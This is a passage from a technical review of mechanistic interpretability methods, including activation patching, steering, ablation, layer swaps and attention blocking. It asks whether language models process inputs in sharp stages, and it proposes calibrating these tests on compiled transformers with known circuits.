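Real models produce flips of this kind. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how models choose among tools, which are external functions such as a weather lookup. As they gradually shifted a model's internal state from one tool towards another, the state's similarity to each tool changed smoothly, but the tool the model called changed in a single step. This happened in all twelve combinations of four tool pairs and three models.

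Patching in both directions can reveal a gradual transfer even if the experimenter records only flips. In the example above, suppose that D is −7 in the base run and +3 in the source run, because the model is more confident on the base prompt. Each portion is again worth 1. With the source instruction patched into the base run, the two answers tie after layer 13, and the patch fails from layer 14 onward. With the base instruction patched into the source run, they tie after layer 17, and the patch fails from layer 18 onward. If the transfer had taken a single layer, both patches would have stopped working at that layer. A gap between the two depths is therefore evidence of a gradual transfer, but the lack of a gap doesn't prove a sharp one, because a gradual transfer also leaves no gap when the margins are equal.

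In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) patched in both directions between an original model and a further-trained version of it, rather than between two prompts. They wanted to find where the further training had made the model treat texts from its training data differently from other texts. They measured the share of this effect that appeared when the original model received the trained model's residual stream, and subtracted the share that remained when the trained model received the original model's.

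This difference also runs from −1 before the first layer to +1 after the last, provided that the two versions share their embeddings and output matrix and the patch covers every position that matters for the score. On one set of mathematics problems, the 95% interval was −1.20 to −0.63 at layer 8 and 0.31 to 0.93 at layer 20. The sign changes somewhere in those twelve layers, and since the second interval stops short of +1, some of the effect probably forms after layer 20. On the other set, the interval at layer 20 ran from −3.04 to 0.59, because Dai and colleagues divided by a total effect that was close to zero. Given these intervals, the experiment can determine little about how many layers the change spans.

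### What a whole-stream patch carries

Patching the residual stream after l layers replaces everything those layers added. If layer 5 computes which tool a request needs and writes the result at the final token, patches at that token after layers 6, 10 and 20 will all carry the result. Wu and colleagues point out that replacing the whole stream therefore can't show where a computation was first performed.

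The largest patching effect will tend to appear near the final layers, whatever the model does. One study replaced the final token's state on a weather request with its state on a greeting. In eleven of twelve models, the original answer's logit changed most when the replacement was made at 89–98% of depth. The study explicitly declines to interpret this as the location of a mechanism.

In another experiment, they patched the final token's state from a request for one tool into a request for another, and measured recovery at eight layers in each of five models. Recovery necessarily reached 100% at the last layer in every model. The table shows estimates, interpolated between their measurements, of where recovery passes 10%, 50% and 90%. Layers are numbered from 0, as in their paper.

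| Model | Layers | 10% recovery | 50% recovery | 90% recovery | Transition width (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 14.1 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 40.1 | 17 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | 19.9 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | 19.4 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | before 12 | 14.7 | 27.0 | at least 15 |

These widths are rough because only eight layers were measured, but the smallest width consistent with the measurements is still at least seven layers in every model. The rise is much steeper in the middle than at the ends. In Qwen 3 4B, recovery goes from 14% at layer 21 to 69% at layer 23, then takes another twelve layers to reach 100%. Each value averages 16 to 24 pairs of requests, so the long tails could come from a slow change on every pair or from sharp changes that happen late on a few.

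### Patching a single sublayer

An experimenter can instead replace only the output of one attention or MLP sublayer and leave in place everything that earlier layers added. This isolates what that sublayer contributes, and the effects of different sublayers don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on two of the same models, and the results differ much from the whole-stream curve. In Qwen 3 4B, replacing the attention output of layer 24 at the final token recovered 41% of the logit difference, but whole-stream recovery rose only from 69% after layer 23 to 70% after layer 24. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 4B, where replacing the attention output of layer 23 alone recovered 44%, while whole-stream recovery rose by only 8 points between layers 21 and 23.

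A likely explanation is that the final token already represents the requested tool before these layers, and their attention uses that representation to look up the tool's name in the list at the start of the prompt. Because the list is the same in both prompts, patching in the source request's representation is enough for the next attention layer to retrieve the source tool's name. If this explanation is right, a layer can do essential work at a depth where the whole-stream curve is flat, and a boundary drawn at the steepest part of that curve would miss that work.

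Recovery scores from patching a single sublayer can also be misleading. Replacing the first layer's attention output at all the request tokens recovered 99% in Qwen, because the patch nearly replaced the request itself. Patching the last MLP's output gave about −24% recovery in both models. In an ordinary run, this MLP lowers the score of whichever tool is ahead. The output copied from the source run therefore lowered the source tool's score, although that tool was already behind in the base run.

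When many components share a computation, each may also show only a small effect. The five most influential of Gemma's 272 attention heads accounted for 22% of the summed attention effect, compared with 6% for the top five of Qwen's 1,152. The middle third of the layers accounted for 33–37% of the summed effect in these models, less than the final third. This is hard to reconcile with a single decision stage in the middle of the network, although summing separately measured effects can count the same information more than once.

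### Where instruction-following begins

Pola and Balasubramanian looked for the depth at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out, which they call onset. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: the lookup task with the glyph and the fruit, naming the person who wanted to go to a given place, and returning the first or last letter of a word. They also chained pairs of tasks, such as looking up the value of a field and then returning that value's first letter.

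They patched the instruction's keyword, such as "glyph", at each layer. The flip rate was high in the early layers, then fell close to zero, which they describe as a sharp handoff. To locate the fall, they fitted a step with at least two layers on each side. They report no bootstrap interval for the break and no transition width.

The prompts differ only in the keyword, so the patching curve had to fall at some point in all three models and all three tasks. Fitting a step to the curve adds no evidence that the fall was sharp. The location of the fall could still be informative, and it varied between tasks and models, which counts against one fixed boundary for instruction-following in general.

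The onset falls at about the same layer for two-task prompts as for single tasks, and Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that the model has determined what to do by that layer. But the onsets would also be similar if attention copied the selected field at the same depth regardless of what the model has to do with it afterwards. Without uncertainty intervals, it is unclear how large a shift the comparison could have detected. Two curves that fall gradually between the same fixed endpoints can easily produce similar step estimates.

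The paper's negative control could not have failed on prompts like its published examples. The control patched tokens from the facts listed in the prompt, which were identical in the base and source versions, and the flip rate was zero at every layer. In the examples, the facts come before the instruction. Llama models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the fact tokens have the same vectors in both runs and patching them changes nothing. Patching a shared token after the instruction would have been a real test.

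The third set of patches, at the final token, had almost no effect before the onset and began to flip answers soon after it. Their flip rate peaked below that of the keyword patches, which they interpret as a weaker, more compressed influence at that position. But patching the final token after the last layer should flip as many answers as patching the keyword before the first layer, because both should reproduce the source answer. If they patched the input to each layer, the last layer could still have drawn on the base prompt, which might explain the shortfall. They should explain the shortfall before drawing conclusions about how strongly each position influences the answer.

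The fall also may not mark the start of execution. The model could look up "orange" at the instruction token "fruit" and only afterwards move the result to the end of the prompt. Most of the execution would then be finished before patching the keyword stopped having an effect. One test uses two prompts that both ask for the fruit but list different ones, "orange" in the first and "apple" in the second. The keyword is the same in both prompts and comes after the fruit that differs, so its curve starts and ends at zero. If patching the keyword from the second prompt into the first in the middle layers changes the answer to "apple", the lookup has already happened at the keyword.

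### A claimed threshold at 62–71% of depth

*Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment*, a preprint self-published on Zenodo, makes a more general claim. It swaps the residual stream between runs in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reports a transition at 62–71% of depth. Swaps before this transition have a negligible effect, while swaps at or after it flip the output immediately. The preprint concludes that representations change continuously but the model's causal commitment to an answer does not. A second version, posted in March 2026 as *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most*, has the same abstract and is filed as a patent. Neither record shows peer review.

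Patching the final position has to produce no effect in early layers and a complete flip in late ones, so finding this pattern in three models is not a replication in the usual sense. The agreement on where the transition occurs is more interesting. Three transitions placed at random would all fall within a span of 9% of network depth only about 2% of the time. If such transitions normally fall between 50% and 90% of depth, for whatever reason, the probability rises to 13%.

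Other results suggest that the range is not general. In the tool-choice experiment, recovery passed 50% at depths from 47% of the network in Llama 3.1 8B to 64% in Qwen 3 4B, and only the two Qwen models fell within 62–71%. However, that experiment used a different task, and recovery may pass 50% at a different depth from the flip. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found early commitment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but at a different depth for factual recall than for planning. A threshold that moves with the task would reflect how the model handles that task and would not divide the whole network.

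The preprint used three controls. One replaced the source vectors with random ones of the same size, another patched a run with its own activations, and the third put the source vectors at the wrong positions. None reproduced the transition. These results show that the right information in the right place causes the flips, and the controls would also catch several coding errors. But they don't test whether the change is sharp, since they would give the same results if the information were transferred gradually.

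The preprint also reports that the margin between the answers moved substantially when the output flipped. The margin is better evidence about sharpness than the flips are, because it can change gradually. If the margin's recovery rose from near 0% to near 100% within one layer on individual prompts, the softmax and the choice of top answer could not explain the jump. Otherwise, a threshold effect would be enough to explain the contrast between smooth representations and abrupt commitment.

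### Zero recovery and full recovery

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found no transition at any depth in his patching curves. He wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, and ran each model on every question twice, once with a correct one-token answer appended and once with an incorrect one. He then patched the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how much the correct token's logit recovered.

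In LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was close to zero at all depths. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 or higher at all depths, reaching 1.38 on one category of question. Mistral 7B gave small positive averages with very large variation. Marín says the LLaMA and Mistral results are consistent with factual processing spread across many layers, but notes that the patches could have missed a localised mechanism. The revised paper, from July 2026, excludes the StableLM results, which he attributes to a coding error that mismatched the layers, so every patch carried information from near the end of the network. In his view, a valid patch could not recover the answer from the input to the first layer.

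In the design he describes, however, a valid patch must produce a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, in every model, because the two runs differ only in their last token. Replacing that token's embedding before the first layer turns the incorrect prompt into the correct one. At any later depth, all the other positions already match, so patching the last one makes the rest of the run identical to the correct run.

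The averages above 1 in StableLM still indicate an error, but the zeros in LLaMA-2 need explaining at least as much. Patching an earlier position by mistake would give exactly zero on every question, but the scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 1. The runs may have differed in more than one token, since the sample answers in the paper's appendix are whole sentences. Dividing by very small logit differences could also have made the scores erratic. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by excluding pairs whose original difference was below 1. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the flat curves are not evidence for distributed processing or against a boundary.

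An experimenter can use the curve's fixed ends to test the code before running a full sweep. Patching every differing token before the first layer should reproduce the source run's output exactly, and patching the final token after the last layer should do the same. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing. These checks take a few runs of the model and would have exposed the problem in LLaMA-2 and StableLM.

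### What a patching result needs to contain

Evidence for a sharp transition should at least include recovery curves for individual prompt pairs, because an average hides the width of the individual transitions. The flip rate should appear beside them to show when the change matters for the output. Patching after every layer is also important, because eight measurements across a 36-layer network can rule out a sharp transition but can't establish one.

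Controls have to match the real patch in size and position. A random displacement should have the same length as the real one at that layer, because vectors at different depths can vary greatly in length. At the 29 layers where the full patch had a substantial effect in the tool-choice study, random displacements with the same length as one component of the real difference changed the logit difference by at most 8.8%. A control at another position should use a token that comes after the prompts diverge, so that the source and base vectors there are not identical.

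The width of the transition needs its own confidence interval. An experimenter could fit a logistic curve to the recovery across layers for each prompt pair, take the median width, and estimate its interval by bootstrap, resampling whole prompt templates. In a 32-layer model, a convincing result would be, for example, recovery below 10% after layer 16 and above 90% after layer 17 on most pairs, with the interval for the median width extending no higher than about one layer. Patching in the opposite direction should place the transition at the same depth.

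An abrupt change in a patching curve would show that information moves abruptly between token positions. One attention head could cause this by copying a keyword in a single layer, even if the MLP sublayers before and after it do the same kind of work.

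## Which interventions could tell two stages from one continuing process?

The usual causal argument for two stages is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes the model's answer only when applied before the boundary and another changes it only when applied after. This is better evidence than the curve for a single intervention, because if the model just became less sensitive to interventions with depth, both effects would shrink together.

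However, a single gradual change can also produce opposite trends. Suppose that a quantity x rises in a straight line from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, and that two interventions have effects of 2(1 − x) and x. The effects are equal when x = 2/3, so the first intervention has the larger effect in the first two-thirds of the network and the second has the larger effect in the last third, even though x changes at the same rate throughout. The effects support a boundary only if they change abruptly and the change has no simpler explanation.

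### Steering the question and steering the answer

*Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reports a double dissociation in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Haim and McNamee used the Months task from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). A typical prompt is "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Twelve starting months and twelve intervals give 144 prompts. They took the month with the highest logit as the model's answer, and Llama was right 95% of the time, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

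Their input-centred intervention alters a token in the question. To steer from one starting month α to another, α′, at layer l, they add the vector

V(α → α′) = mean of h(l) over tokens α′ − mean of h(l) over tokens α

to the residual stream at the month token. The prediction-centred intervention alters the final token. They group the prompts by the model's own answer, γ, and add

V(γ → γ′) = mean final-token h(l) when the answer is γ′ − mean final-token h(l) when the answer is γ

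In both cases, they measure how far the model's preference shifts towards the new answer. The paper's formula appears to contain a slip. It subtracts the old answer's pre-intervention logit from the new answer's logit both before and after the intervention, so the old answer's logit cancels and only the rise in the new answer's logit remains. If the experiments used this formula, steering that raised the logits of all twelve months equally would have counted as a success.

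In all three models, input-centred steering had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and prediction-centred steering had the larger effect in roughly the last third. Steering the interval token instead of the month also worked only in the early layers. Haim and McNamee call the transition sharp, but they plot averages over prompts and report neither the transition's width nor an uncertainty range for its location.

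The geometry of the representations changed more gradually. Haim and McNamee took a thousand Wikipedia passages of each length they studied and tested whether tokens near the end whose representations were far apart also led to very different predictions. When the token was the same in every passage (a full stop), the correlation between distance and difference in predictions rose gradually with depth. When the tokens differed, the angle between their vectors was unrelated to the predictions in early layers and became related to them late in the network. Prediction-centred steering always acts on the same final token, "is", so the gradual result is the closer comparison.

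As a control, they measured how many directions the representations occupy in untrained models. The trained models had different profiles, which suggests that training produces them. But they did not run the steering experiments on untrained models, so they have no such control for the double dissociation.

They also replaced only the direction of a token's vector and kept its length. This worked at the final token in late layers but failed at the input tokens in every layer. The failure is hard to explain because these models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each sublayer, so giving January's embedding the direction of March's should make the first layer treat it almost exactly as March. Until someone explains this, the result is weak evidence that early layers use direction differently from late ones.

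### What moving information would produce

Much of the double dissociation would appear in any model that reads the month at one position and answers at another. As in patching experiments, steering the month token stops working once attention has copied the month to the final token. Engels and colleagues found that this copying happens at layers 15 to 17, which they say is why their interventions on the input token stop working there.

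Every prompt ends in "is", so the steering vector before the first layer is zero, and the prediction-centred effect also has to start at zero. The same would be true of an untrained network, and running both kinds of steering on one would show how much of the crossover comes from the experiment's design.

But copying alone would not make prediction-centred steering work. Among the twelve prompts whose correct answer is March, each starting month and each interval appears once. If the final token held the month and the interval as two separate parts, both would average out, and the steering vector would be zero except for the imbalance from wrong answers. The late effect therefore suggests that the model has combined the month with the interval. Any model that solves the task has to combine them somewhere, but it could do so in a single layer or gradually over ten.

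Measuring how many layers the change takes requires a dissociation at a single token position. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report one in Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. At each sublayer, they searched the final token's vector for three small subspaces, one holding the starting month, one the interval and one the answer. They then patched one subspace at a time from one prompt into another. Just before the MLP of layer 18, patching the month or the interval gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for patching the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while patching the answer succeeded every time.

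Movement between positions can't explain this result, because every patch was at the final token and an MLP works on each position separately. Feucht and colleagues also found that the addition depended mostly on 28 of the MLP's neurons. On ordinary addition problems, setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the MLP's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. This makes it unlikely that a threshold in the output created the step while many layers shared the addition equally.

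It is the best evidence here for an abrupt change in what a model computes, but it concerns one model and tasks that all involve addition. The change is also only one step in a longer calculation. For "six months after August", layer 18 computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The interval reaches the final token at layer 15, and the circular arrangement that represents the months appears there only at layers 22 to 25. The crossover Haim and McNamee describe at about layer 21 of 32 could therefore reflect several events at different depths.

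Attention may account for some of the sharpness in other measurements. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored how strongly each layer of a Qwen3 model combines information from several components rather than passing it along. Using only the MLP sublayers, the score changed gradually with depth. Including attention produced a more distinct peak in the middle layers.

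Psychologists had the same difficulty inferring mental stages from reaction times. Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method, from *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969), varies two features of a task. If blurring a digit adds 30 milliseconds to people's reaction times however long a list they search, the method assigns blurring and list length to separate stages. But James McClelland's *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes* (1979) showed that overlapping processes can give the same additive pattern when each passes partial results to the next. In a simple cascade, each process moves towards its current input at its own rate, k, and the average delay is 1/k₁ + 1/k₂. Slowing one process by 30 milliseconds and the other by 40 adds 70 milliseconds, even though both run at the same time. Additive effects can show that two factors act on different processes, but not that one process ends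 before the other begins. A double dissociation between early and late layers has the same limitation.

### How damage can mislead

More decisive tests disrupt the network in ways that should cause different patterns of damage depending on whether it has two stages or one process of gradual refinement. The damage can be hard to interpret because an intervention can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to stages. Later layers can also compensate for an intervention, which hides part of the damage.

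In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of different models, but the repair was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied between attention heads.

Self-repair can create a false boundary. Suppose all 32 layers of a model contribute equally and, without repair, deleting any one of them would reduce accuracy by 1 unit. If a component in layer 28 makes up for 40% of any earlier loss, deleting one of the first 27 layers reduces accuracy by 0.6 units, while deleting one of the last five reduces it by 1. A plot of these losses would show a step near layer 28 because the repair happens there. Repair spread over many layers would produce a slope instead.

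Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components do not switch on in response to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons. A dose λ of +1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the signal from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution E of a later component closely followed a straight line:

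E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when λ = 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal even in the undamaged model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. In an experiment that only deletes the signal, this lost opposition looks like a backup that has just switched on.

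Applying several doses helps distinguish an abrupt response from a proportional one. Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off, so doses outside the natural range can suggest a threshold that plays no part in normal processing. To compare early and late interventions, an experimenter can also measure the change in the residual stream a fixed number of layers after each one, as well as at the output. The fixed distance leaves the same number of layers for repair in every case.

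### Swapping layers

If a network has two stages, swapping two layers from the same stage should do less damage than swapping two from different stages. The comparison has to use pairs that are equally far apart, because distant layers differ more even when the change is gradual.

In a 32-layer model, 28 pairs of layers are four apart. The table gives the swaps that should do extra damage under three hypotheses.

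| Hypothesis | Swaps that do extra damage |
|---|---|
| Boundary between layers 16 and 17 | 13 with 17, 14 with 18, 15 with 19, 16 with 20 |
| Layer 17 is essential, but there is no boundary | 13 with 17, 17 with 21 |
| Gradual change | None, since damage varies smoothly with depth |

Repeating the test at other distances makes the patterns easier to tell apart. If there is a boundary, the number of damaging swaps equals the distance between the swapped layers, and every damaging swap exchanges layers on opposite sides of the same gap. An essential layer produces two damaging swaps at any distance, if both partners exist.

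Swaps at a single distance in one model give only modest evidence. The 28 pairs contain 25 runs of four neighbouring swaps. If every run were equally likely to do the most damage, the run across a proposed boundary would do so with probability 1/25, giving a p-value of 0.04. Damage from a smooth process could also peak in the middle of the network, so the peak has to be compared with a smooth curve.

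Moving a layer also changes the scale of its input. If later layers make larger updates, a late layer moved to an earlier position will add a large update to a residual stream that is still small. Damage could then rise sharply at the depth where update sizes do. Researchers could test this explanation by rescaling the moved layer's update to the length of the update normally made at that position. Low damage can also mislead, because a layer that does almost nothing can be moved anywhere with little effect. Researchers should therefore report the damage from deleting both layers alongside the damage from swapping them.

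Self-repair tends to make early swaps look safer than late ones. This could hide a boundary in the first half of the network or exaggerate one near the end. Lad and colleagues swapped only neighbouring layers, so they did not compare swaps within a proposed stage to swaps across its boundary at several distances.

### Inserting a state early or late

A shift test moves an intermediate state to a different depth. The experimenter saves the residual stream after layer l on one prompt, patches it in after layer m on another prompt, and measures recovery for every pair of l and m.

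If processing is one gradual refinement, recovery should fall smoothly as layers l and m move apart. If there are two stages, recovery should stay high while both layers are on the same side of the boundary and drop when they are on opposite sides. A plot of recovery for each pair of layers would then show two blocks instead of a diagonal band.

The direction of the shift also matters. Inserting a state a few layers later than where it came from skips some processing and should leave the answer less refined under either hypothesis. Inserting it a few layers earlier makes it pass through some layers twice. This should do little harm if those layers only refine a prediction, but if a boundary separates two kinds of processing, sending a second-stage state back through first-stage layers could do much more harm than a shift of the same size that doesn't cross the boundary.

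The result of an intervention can depend on how the state is inserted. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues changed the weekday in a question by moving its representation around a circle. They measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative value means success. A circle found by fitting a probe at layer 8 gave −2.58 at that layer but 0.029 at layer 6. Another circle from layer 8, found with a sparse autoencoder, gave −2.01 at layer 8 and −2.32 at layer 6. Because the second circle still works two layers earlier, the probe's failure at layer 6 doesn't by itself show a boundary between layers 6 and 8.

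A linear map trained from layer l to layer m can correct for changes in scale and coordinates. Its training must not use the answers, or the map could learn to do some of the missing processing itself. Self-repair affects early and late insertions differently, since an early insertion leaves more layers to correct the state.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, ran a layer-swap experiment, which is much like a shift test. They replaced one layer's activations with another's and measured the effect on the correct answer in GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. After fine-tuning, the models answered "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules, with 93–96% accuracy.

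In GPT-2 and Gemma, the middle layers were the hardest to replace, while DeepSeek's layers became more interchangeable on prompts that contained reasoning rules. Layers were also less interchangeable for conditional rules, such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", than for universal rules, such as "All blue things are nice".

Chauhan and colleagues present these results as heatmaps and don't test for a boundary. They also describe the measure inconsistently, as a change in the correct answer's logit in some places and a correlation between layers in others, so the size of the differences is unclear. Still, a boundary that divided the whole network should appear at a similar depth for both kinds of rule, and the differences they report don't support one. They conclude that reasoning in these models does not progress uniformly through the layers.

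They also patched individual words in the rules. For conditional rules, they replaced the word that states the consequence. In GPT-2, this produced the expected new answer about 50% of the time at the first layer, but only about 5% by layer 6. The success rate started at about 30% in DeepSeek and 25% in Gemma, and fell around layers 4 and 7. For universal rules, the rate never dropped below about 40% in any model, which they interpret as continued processing of the rule in every layer.

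A simpler explanation is that the patches for universal rules often had no effect. A patch applied after the last layer to a token in the middle of the prompt cannot change the answer, so any success there must come from questions the unpatched model already answers as expected. In DeepSeek and Gemma, the success rate was constant across layers. If that includes the last layer, the patch probably changed few answers at any depth, and the contrast between the two kinds of rule is not evidence that the model processes one of them for longer.

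### Blocking attention to the context

Another test blocks a model's attention to part of its prompt from some layer onward. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) used this test to find where models identify the task as translation. Each prompt contained five example translations and a new sentence, marked only with "Q:" and "A:", so the model had to infer the task from the examples or an instruction.

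Attention normally compares a query vector q(i) from the current token with a key vector k(j) from an earlier token. Sia and colleagues changed the score to

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) + m(j)

where m(j) is minus infinity for the tokens they wanted to block and 0 for all others. The softmax then gives the blocked tokens no weight. They applied this from layer l to the end of the network, repeated it for every l, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

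Performance was close to zero when the blocking began in early layers. Around the middle of the network, delaying the blocking by one layer could raise the score by more than 20 points. After that, delaying it made little difference. A longer version of the study, *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models* (2024), found that the score in Llama 3.1 8B rose from near zero to nearly its maximum over a few layers. It levelled off around layer 16 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English.

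| Model | Layers | Where the score levels off | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | About layer 25 | 78% |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | Layers 15–20 | 50–67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Layers 13–16 | 41–50% |

If one stage identifies the task and another carries it out, blocking access to the examples should severely reduce performance before the boundary and have little or no effect after it. If processing is instead a gradual refinement, each extra layer with access to the examples should help a little. The Llama results are closer to the two-stage prediction, although the score rises over more than one layer. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the number of examples had little effect on where the score levelled off.

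But BLEU makes changes look more abrupt than they are. A model that gives slightly more probability to continuing in English than to translating into French will score close to zero, and a small shift in those probabilities can produce a good translation. Measuring the log-probability of the correct translation for each sentence would show whether the probabilities also change abruptly. As in patching experiments, the design also largely fixes the two ends of the curve.

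The most informative comparison is between blocking attention to the examples and blocking attention to the sentence to be translated. When attention to the sentence was blocked, performance in Llama 3.1 began to recover much later and rose more slowly, often levelling off only a few layers before the end. Attention blocking therefore doesn't always produce a steep curve. But this is not a double dissociation, because there is no depth at which the model needs the examples but not the sentence. The name of the task also contains much less information than the sentence, so one continuing process could finish copying it sooner. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) supports this reading with its finding that, on similar prompts in Gemma-2 2B, higher layers gather information from the examples to identify the task.

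The pattern was weaker on a coding task. Llama 2 performed poorly, and its score changed very gradually with the layer at which blocking began. StarCoder2, which specialises in code, showed a more distinct change at layer 19 in its 3-billion-parameter version and at layers 20–23 in its 7-billion-parameter version. The gradual curve could mean that Llama 2 has no distinct stage for recognising this task, but its low maximum score also leaves little room for a steep rise.

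Blocking can create unusual activations even when the blocked tokens no longer matter to the task. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so if a head normally gives 70% of its weight to the examples, blocking them multiplies all its other weights by 3.3. Many heads also place unused attention on the first token of the prompt, and a mask that covers it forces them to put that attention elsewhere. Self-repair can bias the result in the opposite direction, because later layers may recover the task from what the unblocked tokens already contain. The model would then seem to finish reading the examples earlier than it does.

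Replacing the examples would avoid much of this disruption. From layer l onward, the experimenter could let the model attend to activations from English-to-Spanish examples instead of the English-to-French ones, leaving the first token unchanged. If a separate stage identifies the task, each sentence's preference for Spanish over French should fall to near zero within about one layer of l and stay there at all later layers. Under gradual refinement, the preference should shrink over many layers.

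## Would these tests find a boundary that is known to exist?

It is hard to tell whether these tests would find a boundary, because nobody knows where the boundaries lie in an ordinary language model, or whether it has any. Researchers can check by running the tests on models built to have a boundary at a chosen layer, and on abrupt events in trained models that other evidence has already traced to one layer.

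A test's result means little until we know how often the test detects real boundaries and how often it reports one where none exists. If we count every step fitted by least squares as a boundary, both rates are 100%, so a positive result is worthless. A test that finds only 30% of real boundaries gives weak evidence when its result is negative.

### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. Operations that treat each token separately become MLP sublayers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. The compiler assigns operations to layers according to which depend on which, so the researcher knows which layer performs each one.

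One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It compiles to two layers. The table shows what each sublayer adds for the input "xacx".

| Sublayer | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1 | None | – |
| MLP, layer 1 | Marks every "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | Averages the marks so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP, layer 2 | None | – |

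The first MLP writes each result to its own direction in the residual stream, and no other sublayer writes to those directions. The marks are therefore absent before the first MLP and complete after it, so the change is as sharp as possible.

Even so, two standard tools would miss this change. A probe trained to detect "x" would succeed before the first layer, because the token embedding already identifies the token. Patching the residual stream at an "x" would affect later outputs equally whether the patch was applied before or after the first MLP, and would stop affecting them only once the second layer's attention had read the marks.

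Two layers are too few to test an estimate of transition width. A longer program may not compile to more layers, because Tracr merges consecutive token-by-token operations and, where possible, puts operations that can run in parallel into the same layer. For a program to fill eight layers, each step has to use attention and depend on the previous step's result, as in a chain of lookups where each token gives the position of the next.

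Compiled models can be produced in large numbers. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated a large dataset of programs and their compiled weights, then trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. That model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. Nobody can recover programs this way from ordinary language models, so a boundary test that succeeds on compiled models may succeed because their weights are unusually easy to read. Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each sublayer, and most of their weights are zero.

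### Trained models with known circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic models in *InterpBench* by training transformers to copy the internal steps of compiled ones. During training, they patched one matching component in both models, using the same pair of inputs, and penalized the trained model if its output then differed from the compiled model's. Each layer of the compiled model corresponds to the same layer of the trained model.

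A second penalty applies when replacing the activations of components outside the circuit changes the output. Without it, some of these components affected the output even though every matching component behaved correctly. A planted boundary could then spread into layers that were supposed to have no effect on the output.

Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 implement Tracr programs, and the other completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This model has six layers, and each of the three steps in its circuit corresponds to a whole layer.

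Testing on models with known circuits has already changed how two methods compare. ACDC and subnetwork probing both search for the components in a circuit, and they seemed about equally good when researchers judged them mainly against circuits worked out by hand. On 16 of the InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). Tests for boundaries could also rank differently once they are tried on models with known boundaries.

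In these models, setting the output of a component outside the circuit to zero had an effect, but replacing it with its average did not, because training had made the component's contribution constant but not zero. Lad and colleagues deleted layers by setting their updates to zero, so some of the damage they measured could come from removing a constant that later layers rely on. Replacing each update with its average would separate this damage from the damage caused by losing the part of the update that varies with the input.

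Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each performs only one task. They suggest using the collection as a worst-case check, since a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large language model.

### A calibration design

A calibration study of boundary tests could use 16-layer models from the six groups below. When a model counts, each layer checks one token and adds to a total if that token is an "x".

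| Group | Construction | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary | Layers 1–8 count, and layers 9–16 follow a chain of lookups | Sharp, after layer 8 |
| Wide transition | Layers 5–12 do both kinds of work, with a growing share of lookups | Not sharp |
| Gradual refinement | All 16 layers count | Not sharp |
| Scattered switches | Each input changes from counting to lookups at its own depth | No fixed boundary |
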